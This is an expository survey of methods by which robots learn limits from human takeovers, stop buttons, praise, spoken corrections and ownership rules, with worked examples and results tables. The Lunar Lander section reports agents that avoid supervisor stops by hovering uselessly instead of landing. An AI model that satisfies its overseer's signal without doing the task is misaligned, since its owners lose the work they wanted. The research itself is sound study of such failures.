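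HG-DAgger uses the moment when the person steps in only to set a threshold for the novice's "doubt". The novice is a group of neural networks, and its doubt is how much their outputs disagree. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values to get the threshold. Simulated cars that started in situations below the threshold had about a twelfth as many collisions per metre as those that started above it. The threshold is a kind of learned limit, but it rules out unfamiliar situations rather than forbidden ones. A robot that had learned from many demonstrations to carry tea over laptops would probably have low doubt while doing so, because its networks would agree.

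*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) argues that copying only the takeover ignores most of the evidence. Suppose the user lets the tea robot move on its own for 40 seconds, then grabs the arm when the mug is above the laptop and steers it away. HG-DAgger learns how to get away from the laptop, but not that moving over it was a mistake or that the movement before that was fine. The paper proves that a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them.

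In their own method, the robot learns a cost for each action in each state, along with a threshold B that separates good enough from bad. Each takeover yields three kinds of record:

- While the robot drives and nobody steps in, the cost of its actions should be at most B.
- During the last stretch before the takeover, the cost should be above B.
- During the takeover, the person's action should cost less than any alternative.

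Silence here means only that the robot's behavior is good enough, so the robot may act differently from how the person would. It therefore learns something closer to a limit than to an imitation of the person.

The second rule conflicts with Xie and colleagues' method, which treats the robot's plan at the moment of a correction as still acceptable. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 time steps before a takeover as bad, because that was how far ahead their car planned. If a user grabs the arm when the mug is 30 cm from the laptop, a robot using Xie and colleagues' method would treat 30 cm as allowed, while one using the second rule would treat it as too close. Which is correct depends on whether this user acts before or after the robot reaches the limit, and the record of the takeover doesn't show that.

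Spencer and colleagues compared the methods on a real one-tenth-scale car, with a human expert teaching it a sharp right turn. HG-DAgger stopped colliding after 223 samples of human driving, while their own method needed 311. HG-DAgger also stayed slightly further from obstacles, but its steering was about 60% jerkier because most of the driving it had copied was swerving out of trouble. So on the real car, using silence made the steering smoother but didn't reduce the amount of human help needed to prevent collisions. In simulation, the new method learned faster than HG-DAgger and drove better. The simulations also showed that a supervisor can step in too readily as well as too rarely, because one who steps in at every small flaw never lets the car make the mistakes it would learn from.

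### Working out from a stop where the danger is

Marking a fixed number of steps as bad is crude, because some people stop a robot well before a hazard and others wait. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed stretch with a probability:

P(stop) = 1 − exp( −α · E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] )

Here c₀ is the danger of what the robot is doing now, c₁ is the danger one step later, and so on along the path the person expects the robot to take. E is the average over random outcomes. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the person gives to danger further ahead, and α sets how readily they press the button. Higher values of either describe a more cautious person.

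The robot doesn't know c, so it infers c from the stops with Bayes' rule. Suppose the tea robot's path will take it over a laptop in 3 steps and over some papers in 10, spending one step above each. Exactly one of the two is off limits, and the robot starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. With α = 1, γ = 0.8 and a danger of 1 for the forbidden object, a person protecting the laptop would press stop now with probability 1 − exp(−0.8³) = 0.40. A person protecting the papers would do so with probability 1 − exp(−0.8¹⁰) = 0.10. If the person presses stop, the probability that the laptop is off limits rises from 0.5 to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80.

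Silence is also evidence. The two people would stay silent with probabilities 0.60 and 0.90, so if no stop comes, the probability for the laptop falls to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90) = 0.40. One silence is weaker evidence than one stop, but after ten silences like this one, the probability would be below 2%. That conclusion is sound only if somebody was watching, and the formula doesn't account for a user who has left the room.

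Poletti and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with one goal and five hazards. After 100 rounds with a simulated teacher, the agent collected about five times as much reward as the best of three agents trained without stops. This was the easiest possible case, because the teacher generated its stops from the same formula that the agent used to interpret them. When the agent plans, it subtracts its estimate of the danger from the reward. The limit it has inferred therefore acts as a penalty, which a large enough reward could outweigh.

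To test whether the formula predicts when people stop an agent, the researchers showed 100 volunteers nine videos of an agent and asked when, if at all, they would stop it. They compared the answers for four of the videos with the formula's predictions at four values of γ. For three of those four videos, the volunteers' median stopping point was close to at least one prediction. This test is fairly lenient because a different γ could fit each video.

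### Land, hover or crash

A robot can also learn to avoid stops without working out where the danger is. In *RLIF* (2023), a person's decision to intervene is the reward signal, and the robot learns by trial and error to act in ways that lead to the fewest interventions. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the person doesn't have to be an expert at the task.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) works out what such a robot learns. One of its test cases is Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should touch down gently. Suppose a supervisor stops the craft whenever it is falling fast near the ground. We can compare three policies, using invented numbers for how the craft spends its time under each.

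| Policy | High up | Descending gently near the ground | Falling fast near the ground | Time that draws stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Hover | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Crash | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Each row gives a point whose coordinates are the three shares of time. A craft that lands on half of its runs and hovers on the other half lies midway between the landing and hovering points, and all the possible mixtures fill a triangle. The stop rate is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so it changes evenly across the triangle, from 10% at the crash corner to zero along the whole edge between landing and hovering. A robot that only tries to avoid stops has no reason to prefer one point on that edge to another.

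The full problem has the same structure in many more dimensions. Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how much time it spends taking each action in each state, with later time counting for less. The achievable combinations of these times form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. The policies with the fewest stops form one of its faces, which may be a single corner or a very large region. An action that never draws a stop itself can still take a policy off this face if it leads to a state where a stop is unavoidable.

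How much a robot can learn from stops depends on how much the policies that best avoid them differ in usefulness. If landing is worth 100 points and hovering is worth none, the gap is 100 points. A supervisor who stopped the craft whenever it departed from the best action would leave only one such policy, which is to land. A supervisor who only prevents disasters leaves many useless policies that avoid stops just as well. In the researchers' experiment with this kind of supervisor, the craft trained by *RLIF*'s method avoided stops by staying away from the ground.

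Hovering respects the limit, and every policy on the face obeys the supervisor, so the stops have worked if the aim is only to learn what is forbidden. But a tea robot that avoids stops by never leaving the kitchen is useless, and its owner will probably want the limit removed. The robot needs some source of information besides stops to learn what it is supposed to do.

### Using earlier training to choose

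Pronovost and colleagues take that information from the policy that the robot had before anyone stopped it, for instance one trained to copy demonstrations. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning or RIFT, makes this sum as large as possible:

− (stops) − ω · (departure from the prior policy)

The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, applied to the robot's choice of action in each state. The constant ω sets the weight given to the departure.

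In a simplified version, the lander picks one of the three policies at the start of each run. The best compromise multiplies each policy's prior probability by exp(−stop rate / ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the prior policy lands on 30% of runs, hovers on 5% and crashes on 65%. With ω = 0.01, the factor for crashing is exp(−10), or about 0.00005, and the other two factors are 1. The lander now lands on 86% of runs, hovers on 14% and almost never crashes. Landing is still six times as likely as hovering, as under the prior policy, because both have the same factor.

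If the prior had hovered in 30% of runs and landed in 5%, the same calculation would have produced a craft that mostly hovers. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing a point on the face suits every task. To create a case where the prior doesn't help, they also trained one from scratch using only stops. That prior landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely changed the rate.

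The researchers varied how informative the stops were by changing how large a mistake the supervisor tolerated. *RLIF*'s method did well with a strict supervisor and got worse as the supervisor tolerated more. RIFT improved on the prior policy at every level of tolerance, and its advantage was largest when the stops carried little information and the prior policy was good. The researchers also tested late and unreliable stops in Lunar Lander, where a run had to score at least 200 points to count as a success.

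| Fault in the stops | Success when only avoiding stops | Success with RIFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62–66% | 99% |
| Every stop 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Every stop 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| 99% of the stops that were due go missing | 20% | 95% |
| An unwarranted stop in 80% of runs | 47% | 92% |
| An unwarranted stop in 99% of runs | 59% | 61% |

Missing stops do little harm because they weaken the penalty without changing which behavior it applies to. Unwarranted stops do more harm because each one ends a run early and hides what would have happened next. The figures count successful landings, not violations of the limit. The success rate hardly changes when stops come 64 steps late, which suggests that the prior policy supplied much of the skill.

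The limit that RIFT learns still covers only what the supervisor stops. When the supervisor reacted only to horizontal motion, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground. The results were more encouraging when the supervisor was so strict that it would have stopped even the expert's landings. RIFT then learned to come down more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

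The results also depended on how the training program handled a stop. If the program treats a stop as the true end of a run, the craft loses all the reward it could have earned later. In one test with no penalty for stops, this loss alone taught the craft to avoid them and ruined its landings. RIFT instead estimates the reward that would have followed if the run had continued.

The supervisor in these experiments was a program rather than a person, usually one that had already learned to play nearly perfectly. Its delays were constant and its errors random, whereas people's delays vary and their errors can follow patterns. Someone who often misses problems in the evening, for example, would consistently give the robot fewer corrections for problems that occur then.

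### Two readings of praise

Approval needs even less effort than a takeover, but the same thumbs up can mean "this is good" or "this is better than before". In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built their TAMER framework on the first reading. The agent learns to predict how much praise or blame each action would get in the current state, and usually picks the action with the best predicted feedback. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, using one key for praise and another for blame. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The closest earlier agent they found had cleared about 42 at that stage, and it soon got worse.

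A robot that learns from praise can abandon a behaviour the user still likes when the praise fades. Suppose the tea robot can take the detour round the laptop or the direct route over it, and each tap on the praise button is worth 1. The user is delighted with the first detour and taps four times, so the robot rates the detour at 4. It rates the direct route at 2, from earlier praise for quick deliveries. The detour soon becomes routine, and the user gives it only one tap. If the robot corrects half of its prediction error each time, the detour's rating drops from 4 to 2.5, and after another single tap to 1.75. The direct route now has the higher rating, so the robot carries the tea over the laptop, even though the user praised every detour.

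Complete silence wouldn't have caused this. TAMER makes no update without feedback, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or no longer paying attention. A version that counted silence as a score of zero would have dropped the detour after two deliveries without feedback.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, produced the same effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They trained it with TAMER to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

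Their alternative, COACH, uses the second reading. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the robot would do on average under its current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and V is the total to expect from carrying on as usual. Once the robot always takes the detour, the detour is the usual behaviour and its advantage is zero. A trainer who stops praising it is then giving exactly the right feedback. After each signal f, COACH changes the policy's parameters θ by

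Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size and the last term is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Any positive f therefore strengthens the habit, however small it is. With α = 0.5 and a simple two-way choice, a robot that takes the detour 80% of the time would go up to 83% after one tap and 85% after a second.

MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train the TurtleBot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes, although the trainer was one of the researchers. *Interactive Learning* shows that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback matches the advantage, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant under the same condition. But a real trainer can't see the policy and has to guess it from the robot's behaviour. Engineers must also tell the robot how far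 back each signal refers. The TurtleBot used a delay of 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that just over a second worked for its task and trainers.

An online experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues provides evidence that people do judge relative to current behaviour. The researchers asked participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones, so the task happened to include a limit. Each participant watched two rounds of bad, middling or good behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, a middling dog took a needlessly long route around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the long route, and the researchers compared participants' ratings of its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was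 +9.8 from participants whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been middling, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

That first step broke no rule in any of the three groups, so a robot that treated the negative marks as signs of a violation would have learned to avoid a permitted square.

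## Learning explicit rules from questions, instructions and spoken corrections

The people training the virtual dog could have avoided the confusion with one sentence, "keep off the green squares". A robot that can already recognise a green square can learn the limit from this single example by storing the sentence as a rule. Its owner can also read the rule, ask whether it was the reason for a refusal, and delete it. Owners can't do this with limits stored in learned weights, so nobody could take back the mistaken "up" in Xie and colleagues' drone game. A written rule is also easy to copy to a second robot or add to a robot constitution, a list of rules for a whole fleet.

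A robot can learn from spoken corrections without forming an explicit rule. In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) let people correct a two-armed robot by voice. A spoken command immediately overrides the robot's own choice and later becomes training data for the network that picks the next step. On tasks such as packing a bag, this training raised the success rate from 15% to 45%. But the corrections are spread across the network's weights, so nobody can look up whether the robot has learned a particular one, or remove it without retraining.

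### Whose mug is it?

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system at Yale that learns what a robot may do with other people's belongings. It runs on Baxter, a two-armed robot, and keeps three kinds of record:

- A graph links each object to its possible owners, with a probability on each link. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people can own something together.
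- A list of rules forbids actions on objects that meet certain conditions. For example, `forbid trash if ownedBy any` means that the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody.
- A list of permissions covers single objects, including exceptions. The robot might be free to handle all of Blake's things except a favourite pencil.

The conditions in the rules are predicates, properties that an object either has or lacks, such as belonging to a certain person, being a certain colour or lying in a certain area. The robot can only learn rules built from these predicates, so it needs a predicate for "fragile" to learn a rule about fragile things. It may do anything that no rule or permission forbids.

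Because the robot can be unsure who owns an object, it can break even a rule written without exceptions. Suppose it is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows. The rule against throwing the wallet away then applies to degree 0.75, and the robot obeys only if this exceeds a threshold that the user has set. With a threshold of 0.8, the robot throws the wallet away.

People can teach the system a rule by stating it or by giving examples. A single remark may give the robot several pieces of information. For example, someone who stops the robot from taking a mug and says "Don't, that's Casey's!" has named the owner, forbidden one action on one object, and given a reason that would apply to Casey's other things.

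When the robot has only examples, it searches for a rule that fits them. It starts with the broadest possible rule, which forbids the action on every object, and adds conditions until the rule covers the forbidden object and as few permitted ones as possible. Suppose a user tells the robot not to throw away Casey's red notebook but lets it throw away a red flyer that nobody owns. A rule against throwing away red things would wrongly forbid throwing away the flyer too. "Owned by Casey" and "owned by anyone" both fit, and the robot can't tell which is right until it gets an example involving someone else's property. If a user later permits something that a rule forbids, the system removes that case from the rule and keeps the rest.

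Tan and colleagues assume that when people state a rule outright, they may leave out conditions but seldom mean something broader than they say. "Don't touch my stuff!" might mean "while I'm using it", but it almost never means "don't touch anyone's stuff". The system therefore narrows a stated rule if it conflicts with earlier examples, and never widens it. This reduces the risk of overly strict rules, but a robot told about one person's belongings has to learn about everyone else's separately.

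### Working out the owner from an objection

Once the robot has a rule about ownership, it can use an objection to find out who owns what. The system applies Bayes' rule:

P(A owns it | action forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) · P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

The robot computes the two probabilities of "forbidden" on the right from its current rules. Suppose it gives a 0.3 chance that Alexis owns a cardboard box, and its only relevant rule is the one against throwing away owned things. That rule forbids throwing the box away with probability 0.3, and would do so with probability 1 if Alexis owned it. If someone tells the robot not to throw the box away, the probability that Alexis owns it becomes 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. But suppose the box is red and the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things. Its rules then forbid throwing the box away whether or not Alexis owns it, so the result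 is 1 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.3 and the robot learns nothing about the owner from the objection.

In the first result, the robot is far too confident. The person may have objected because the box contains broken glass, but a robot without a rule about glass would become certain that the box is Alexis's. An objection that the robot didn't expect could mean that it has a fact wrong or that it lacks a rule. Tan and colleagues use a rule of thumb to choose between these explanations. If more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with what the rules predict, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what. They would have preferred to weigh both explanations together, but had no principled way to estimate in advance how likely each possible rule was.

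The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to three simulated people. There were three hidden rules, one each for throwing away, picking up and collecting blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer.

| What the robot knew about owners | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
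| Every owner for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners with 40–80% certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%. With few or noisy examples, the learned rules often meant something quite different from the true ones, even when they gave the right answer for most blocks. Because the rules are readable, a user can spot a wrong rule and state the correct one, but only if they check the list. In a second test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and it received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that never learned.

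On the real Baxter, one of the researchers said "No Baxter, that's mine!" as the robot was about to discard a red object. The robot revised its plans to treat the object as forbidden, guessed correctly that the other red objects had the same owner, and left them alone. When a second person asked it to throw one of them away, it refused and apologised, but it complied once that person claimed to be the sole owner. The system accepts claims of ownership without checking them, so anyone can lift the limit by lying. It also can't represent borrowing or decide between conflicting norms.

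### A robot that asks what it may do in each room

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) had a robot ask what it was allowed to do, whereas the Yale robot mostly waited for someone to object. They drove Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, through ten places on the Penn State campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each place, Pepper looked around and guessed what kind of room it was in, and the experimenter confirmed or corrected the guess. Pepper then asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do one of six things there: talk loudly, talk quietly, be quiet, listen, watch or walk. Three questions took about ten seconds.

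Pepper stores each answer as a norm for that kind of room, with an interval [α, β] that shows how well supported the permission is. The intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, which separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. α is the share of belief behind "permitted", 1 − β is the share behind "not permitted", and β − α is the share not committed to either. So [1, 1] means certainly permitted, [0, 0] means certainly not permitted, and [0, 1] means the robot has no evidence either way. An ordinary probability of 0.5 could mean either evenly balanced evidence or no evidence.

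In the first library, the experimenter answered that Pepper was not permitted to talk quietly, so it stored [0, 0]. In the second library, the answer was yes, and the interval became [0, 0.5]. The numbers match an average of the old interval with [0, 1]:

- lower end: (0 + 0) / 2 = 0
- upper end: (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5

Half of the robot's belief is still assigned to "not permitted" and half is now uncommitted. None is assigned to "permitted", even though one of the two answers was yes. For talking quietly in a kitchen, Pepper ended up with [0.5, 1], and the same arithmetic gives this interval for a yes followed by a no. The order of one yes and one no therefore changes the resulting norm. Because a single answer is enough for complete certainty, the first person Pepper asks has a lot of influence.

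The disagreement about libraries may also arise simply because libraries have different rules. Pepper describes a situation only by the kind of room, so it can't store "quiet talk is fine on the ground floor but not in the reading room". The wide interval represents a real difference between two places as doubt about one norm.

A robot must also recognise the kind of room it is in to apply the norms tied to it. Pepper guessed correctly in four of the five cases where the kind of room was new and in four of the five where it was familiar. A person corrected the mistakes before any questions about norms, but a robot working alone that mistook a library for a kitchen would apply kitchen norms. Ayub and Wagner left acting on the norms to future work, and their experimenter chose the answers to agree with earlier studies of norms. The test therefore shows that a robot can collect permissions quickly,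 but not that it then behaves well.

### Turning a spoken correction into a stored sentence

Both of these systems need engineers to define the predicates or actions in advance, but a large language model can work with whatever words people use. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that uses GPT-4 in this way to control a Franka arm.

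Suppose a user asks the robot to put the scissors in the top drawer, and it reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut. The user tells it to open the drawer first. DROC then takes these steps:

1. The language model decides whether the correction concerns the plan or the details of a movement, such as "move a little bit to the right". This one concerns the plan, so the model writes a new plan.
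2. When the plan or movement is finished, the model looks back over the exchange and extracts whatever could be useful in similar tasks. Here, that is the fact that the robot can grasp only one thing at a time.
3. DROC saves this under the name of the task.
4. When a new task arrives, the model picks out stored tasks with a similar meaning. If words aren't enough, DROC also compares images, for instance to find an earlier drawer with the same sort of handle. It adds the knowledge it finds to the instructions for the planner.

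Zha and colleagues compared how DROC and Code as Policies handle corrections to movements. Code as Policies is an earlier system in which a language model writes the robot's program and treats each correction as a new instruction. DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections in the first round, and few or none after two rounds of practice. Three of the authors, who knew the system well, gave the corrections.

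To test learning from corrections to plans, the researchers taught the robot on one task and counted the corrections it needed on a related one. The comparison system saved and retrieved whole plans without extracting the lesson from the corrections.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Corrections with DROC | With saved plans only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's preference | Stationery goes in the white drawer | 0.5 | 1 |
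| What is feasible | The robot has one hand | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | Clothes of the same type go together | 0 | 1.5 |
| State of the scene | The white shelf is full | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The averages all show the same trend, but they come from only three trials of each of seven pairs of tasks. Most of this knowledge helps the robot do the task and isn't a limit. The same store could hold limits such as "no hot drinks above the laptop", and scope would then matter, because the stored sentences don't state when or for which robots they are true. "The white shelf is full" stops being true when someone takes a book away, and "The robot has one hand" is true of this arm but not of Baxter.

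The correction may also have been false when it was given. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes treating a user's correction as a hypothesis until the robot's own observations support or contradict it, or until the robot has gone to check. That would work for a claim about a shelf, but not for an instruction like "keep drinks away from my laptop", which a robot can't confirm with its camera.

DROC adds its stored sentences to the planner's instructions. The language model will usually follow them, but no other part of the system blocks a plan that breaks one.

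### Turning a spoken warning into a forbidden area

In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) connect spoken limits to a controller that does enforce them. Their robots drive around a building and already avoid walls and furniture. The method is for things a robot could drive over but shouldn't, such as an expensive rug or a floor behind caution tape.

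When a person says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model, which relates text to images, draws a box around the matching part of the camera image. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in the box, so the robot can mark that patch of floor on its map. The robot then adds this patch to its failure set, the states it must never enter, which already includes the walls.

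The robot must avoid both the failure set and any state from which it can't help entering that set. One of the simulated robots couldn't drive slower than 10 cm a second or turn faster than one radian a second, so its tightest turn had a radius of 10 cm. If it was 8 cm from the long edge of a rug and heading straight for it, it would cross the edge whatever it did next. The method, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes all such states, allowing for drift that the robot can't control. The ordinary planner drives as long as the robot is outside them. When the robot is about to enter one, the safety controller takes over and steers away. This arrangement resembles Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, except that it looks further ahead and the limit comes from one sentence instead of hours of labelled examples.

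Computing the doomed states from scratch is slow, so the robot starts from its previous solution and updates only what the new patch affects. In one simulated test, the update took three seconds. A warning six seconds into the drive came early enough, but one at twelve seconds came too late, and the robot then left the forbidden area as fast as it could. A late warning is less harmful here than a late push in Xie and colleagues' method, because the robot still learns the right limit even if it crosses the rug once.

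Santos and colleagues tested the system on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, with caution tape on the floor.

| Robot | Stayed out of the taped area and clear of obstacles | Time to goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner that knows only mapped obstacles | No, it drove through the tape | 17.6 s |
| Planner that also gets the spoken limit | No, it hit an obstacle | Never arrived |
| Spoken limit enforced by the safety controller | Yes | 26.2 s |

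The safety controller was in charge for 29% of the successful drive. The planner in the middle row processed the warning correctly and steered round the tape but then hit something else, so applying the limit was not enough to prevent a collision. The measurements cover a single scenario. The researchers showed two others, one with a coffee spill and one with dog toys and laundry, only on video.

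The guarantee also covers only the patch that the vision-language model marks, and that patch depends on the user's wording. In a simulated home gym, "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. For a rug in a hallway, four wordings all gave about the right area. The update only adds to the failure set, so when someone takes the tape down, the robot has no step for removing the patch, although one would be easy to build on a map.

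### House rules in current models

DROC uses GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests how well current models behave as household robots. A model receives the view from a simulated robot's camera and what the residents say, then chooses from a set of commands such as fetching, speaking and switching off a device. The 750 scored episodes span six simulated weeks. One week follows a Korean family at Lunar New Year and tests rules specific to that home, and another tests safety.

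| Model | All episodes | Home-specific norms | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 87% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 82% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 77% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 78% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 69.3% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 37% | 22% |

In the home-specific episodes, a robot gets no credit for simply refusing. In a typical house-rule case, speakers must stay off after 10 p.m., but the television may run silently with captions. When a resident asks for the news at 11:10 p.m., the robot passes only if it turns on the picture and captions without the sound.

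The models follow the rules they get, even odd ones. Kim and colleagues reversed the norms in 11 episodes, so that, for example, children had to be served before their elders. The models had passed 57 cases under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those under the reversed rules. In the remaining case, the model reached its call limit by repeatedly searching its memory.

Some tests correct the robot in the middle of an action. For example, a robot picks up a grapefruit drink, the resident says they don't drink it any more, and the robot has to put it back. The best models from each provider passed about 88% of these episodes on average, making this one of the three strongest of the 15 skills. The test ends with the episode, so it doesn't measure whether the robot remembers the correction the following week.

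Models did less well at following house rules, one of four skills that together accounted for 43% of the household episodes in which leading models failed because they aimed at the wrong thing. In one episode, the family has set aside food for a ceremony, and Grandma later says that everyone may share it. When Emma asks for something filling before an exam, she should get the rice cakes. Kimi K3 and a smaller model that the researchers had trained for such situations both recalled the rule but missed that it had ended, so they told her that the ceremony food was off limits.

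In all of these episodes, the robot receives the house rules as text, so *LUDIUS* tests whether a model can apply a stated rule but not whether a robot can work out the right rule from a brief objection. The best models now apply stated rules most of the time.

### How far "not there" reaches

People rarely state the whole rule when they correct a robot. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." The objection fits either a rule against putting water near laptops or a rule against putting it near edges. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, only the edge rule still forbids the original spot.

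A correction that names an object can still be ambiguous, because "not near my laptop" could mean one laptop or all electronics. The Yale system would take the sentence literally or narrow it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which broadens it. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds distance from the laptop to the features the robot considers, widens that feature to cover all electronics, and drops features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much each feature matters, so the result is a reward rather than a strict limit.

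Widening saves the user from repeating the correction for the phone and the tablet. In a study, 12 participants rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than a method that only added features and one that only removed them. But the researchers had told participants which preference to teach, such as avoiding electronics while carrying coffee. The study therefore shows that the model can find a sensible general rule when one exists, but not how often a person who says "laptop" means only the laptop. The researchers acknowledge that the method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are the ones a robot most needs a person to teach.

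*CRAFT* keeps several possible interpretations of a correction and uses later feedback to choose between them. If the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical situation, it follows that verdict. Otherwise it combines three predictions, one from similar memories, one from about 1,800 candidate rules and one from a simple statistical model that covers anything the rules can't express. The better each source has predicted earlier verdicts, the more weight it gets. In the glass of water example, suppose the laptop rule and the edge rule start out equally likely and the robot allows a 5% chance that a verdict is misleading. If the robot puts the next glass near the edge, away from the laptop, and the person accepts it, the probability of the laptop rule rises to 0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

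On 150 simulated sites, Zhang and colleagues scored each job as 1 for an acceptable action, −1 for an unacceptable one and 0 for holding back. In new situations, the combined method averaged 0.56, compared with 0.49 for memory alone and 0.86 for a robot given the true rule. When the hidden rule changed without notice and situations recurred, the combined method did slightly worse than memory alone because it relied on verdicts from before the change. A version of CarryOn, a system in which a language model edits its own notes, did worse than the combined method while the rules stayed fixed but recovered better after a change, completing 22 of 30 jobs acceptably compared with 17 for the combined method.

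To learn whether the edge matters, the robot must ask or put a glass there and see what happens. In new situations, about 12 of every 100 jobs ended in an action that broke the hidden rule. That rate may be tolerable for a glass of water, but not for every limit. The researchers tried once to study cases where one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, but the study failed its own validity check, and they make no claim about safety.

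## When people correct a robot, and how that distorts what it learns

All of these learning methods rely on assumptions about why people step in. Xie and colleagues assume that a person acts before the robot crosses the limit. Spencer and colleagues assume that if a person doesn't step in, the robot is doing well enough. Most methods assume that a person who pushes the robot intends whatever change the push makes. Researchers have begun testing these assumptions on people, mostly in small studies, and several of the assumptions don't hold up well.

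### People react to a lack of progress

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. To assess the robot's behavior at each moment, the researchers had trained a reference policy for each task and an estimate, V, of the reward the robot could still expect. The robot's actions looked almost the same when people took over as at other times, although they should have looked worse if people were reacting to bad actions. But V had usually stopped rising or begun to fall before a takeover.

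The researchers therefore built a simulated supervisor that is likely to intervene when V has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps, and unlikely to otherwise. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as tests with real people. Rankings from simulated supervisors that react to single bad actions, like the one in *RLIF*, matched the human results less closely. The human ranking came from only four participants and two tasks, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with results from simulated supervisors.

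Lack of progress is a poor sign that a robot has broken a limit. A tea robot that has paused in front of a laptop to look for a way round is obeying the limit but making no progress. If its impatient owner grabs the arm, a method that marks the last stretch before a takeover as bad will wrongly include the pause. A robot that moves straight over the laptop makes good progress while breaking the limit. The tasks in the study rewarded only success, so the results don't show how quickly people react to a violation.

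The takeovers were also worse than both the reference policy and people's own demonstrations. The trained robots often settled on a different solution from the one people had steered them towards, such as grasping an object from the other side. A robot that treated a takeover as the only permitted way to do something would learn a limit that nobody wanted.

Operators' experience also affects when they step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced operators, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. Expertise had a moderate effect (partial η² = 0.10, roughly the share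 of variation it explains once other factors are set aside), while the choice of tunnel had a larger one (0.31). If a robot treated the moment of intervention as the limit of what is allowed, it would learn a stricter limit from a novice than from an experienced operator watching the same failure.

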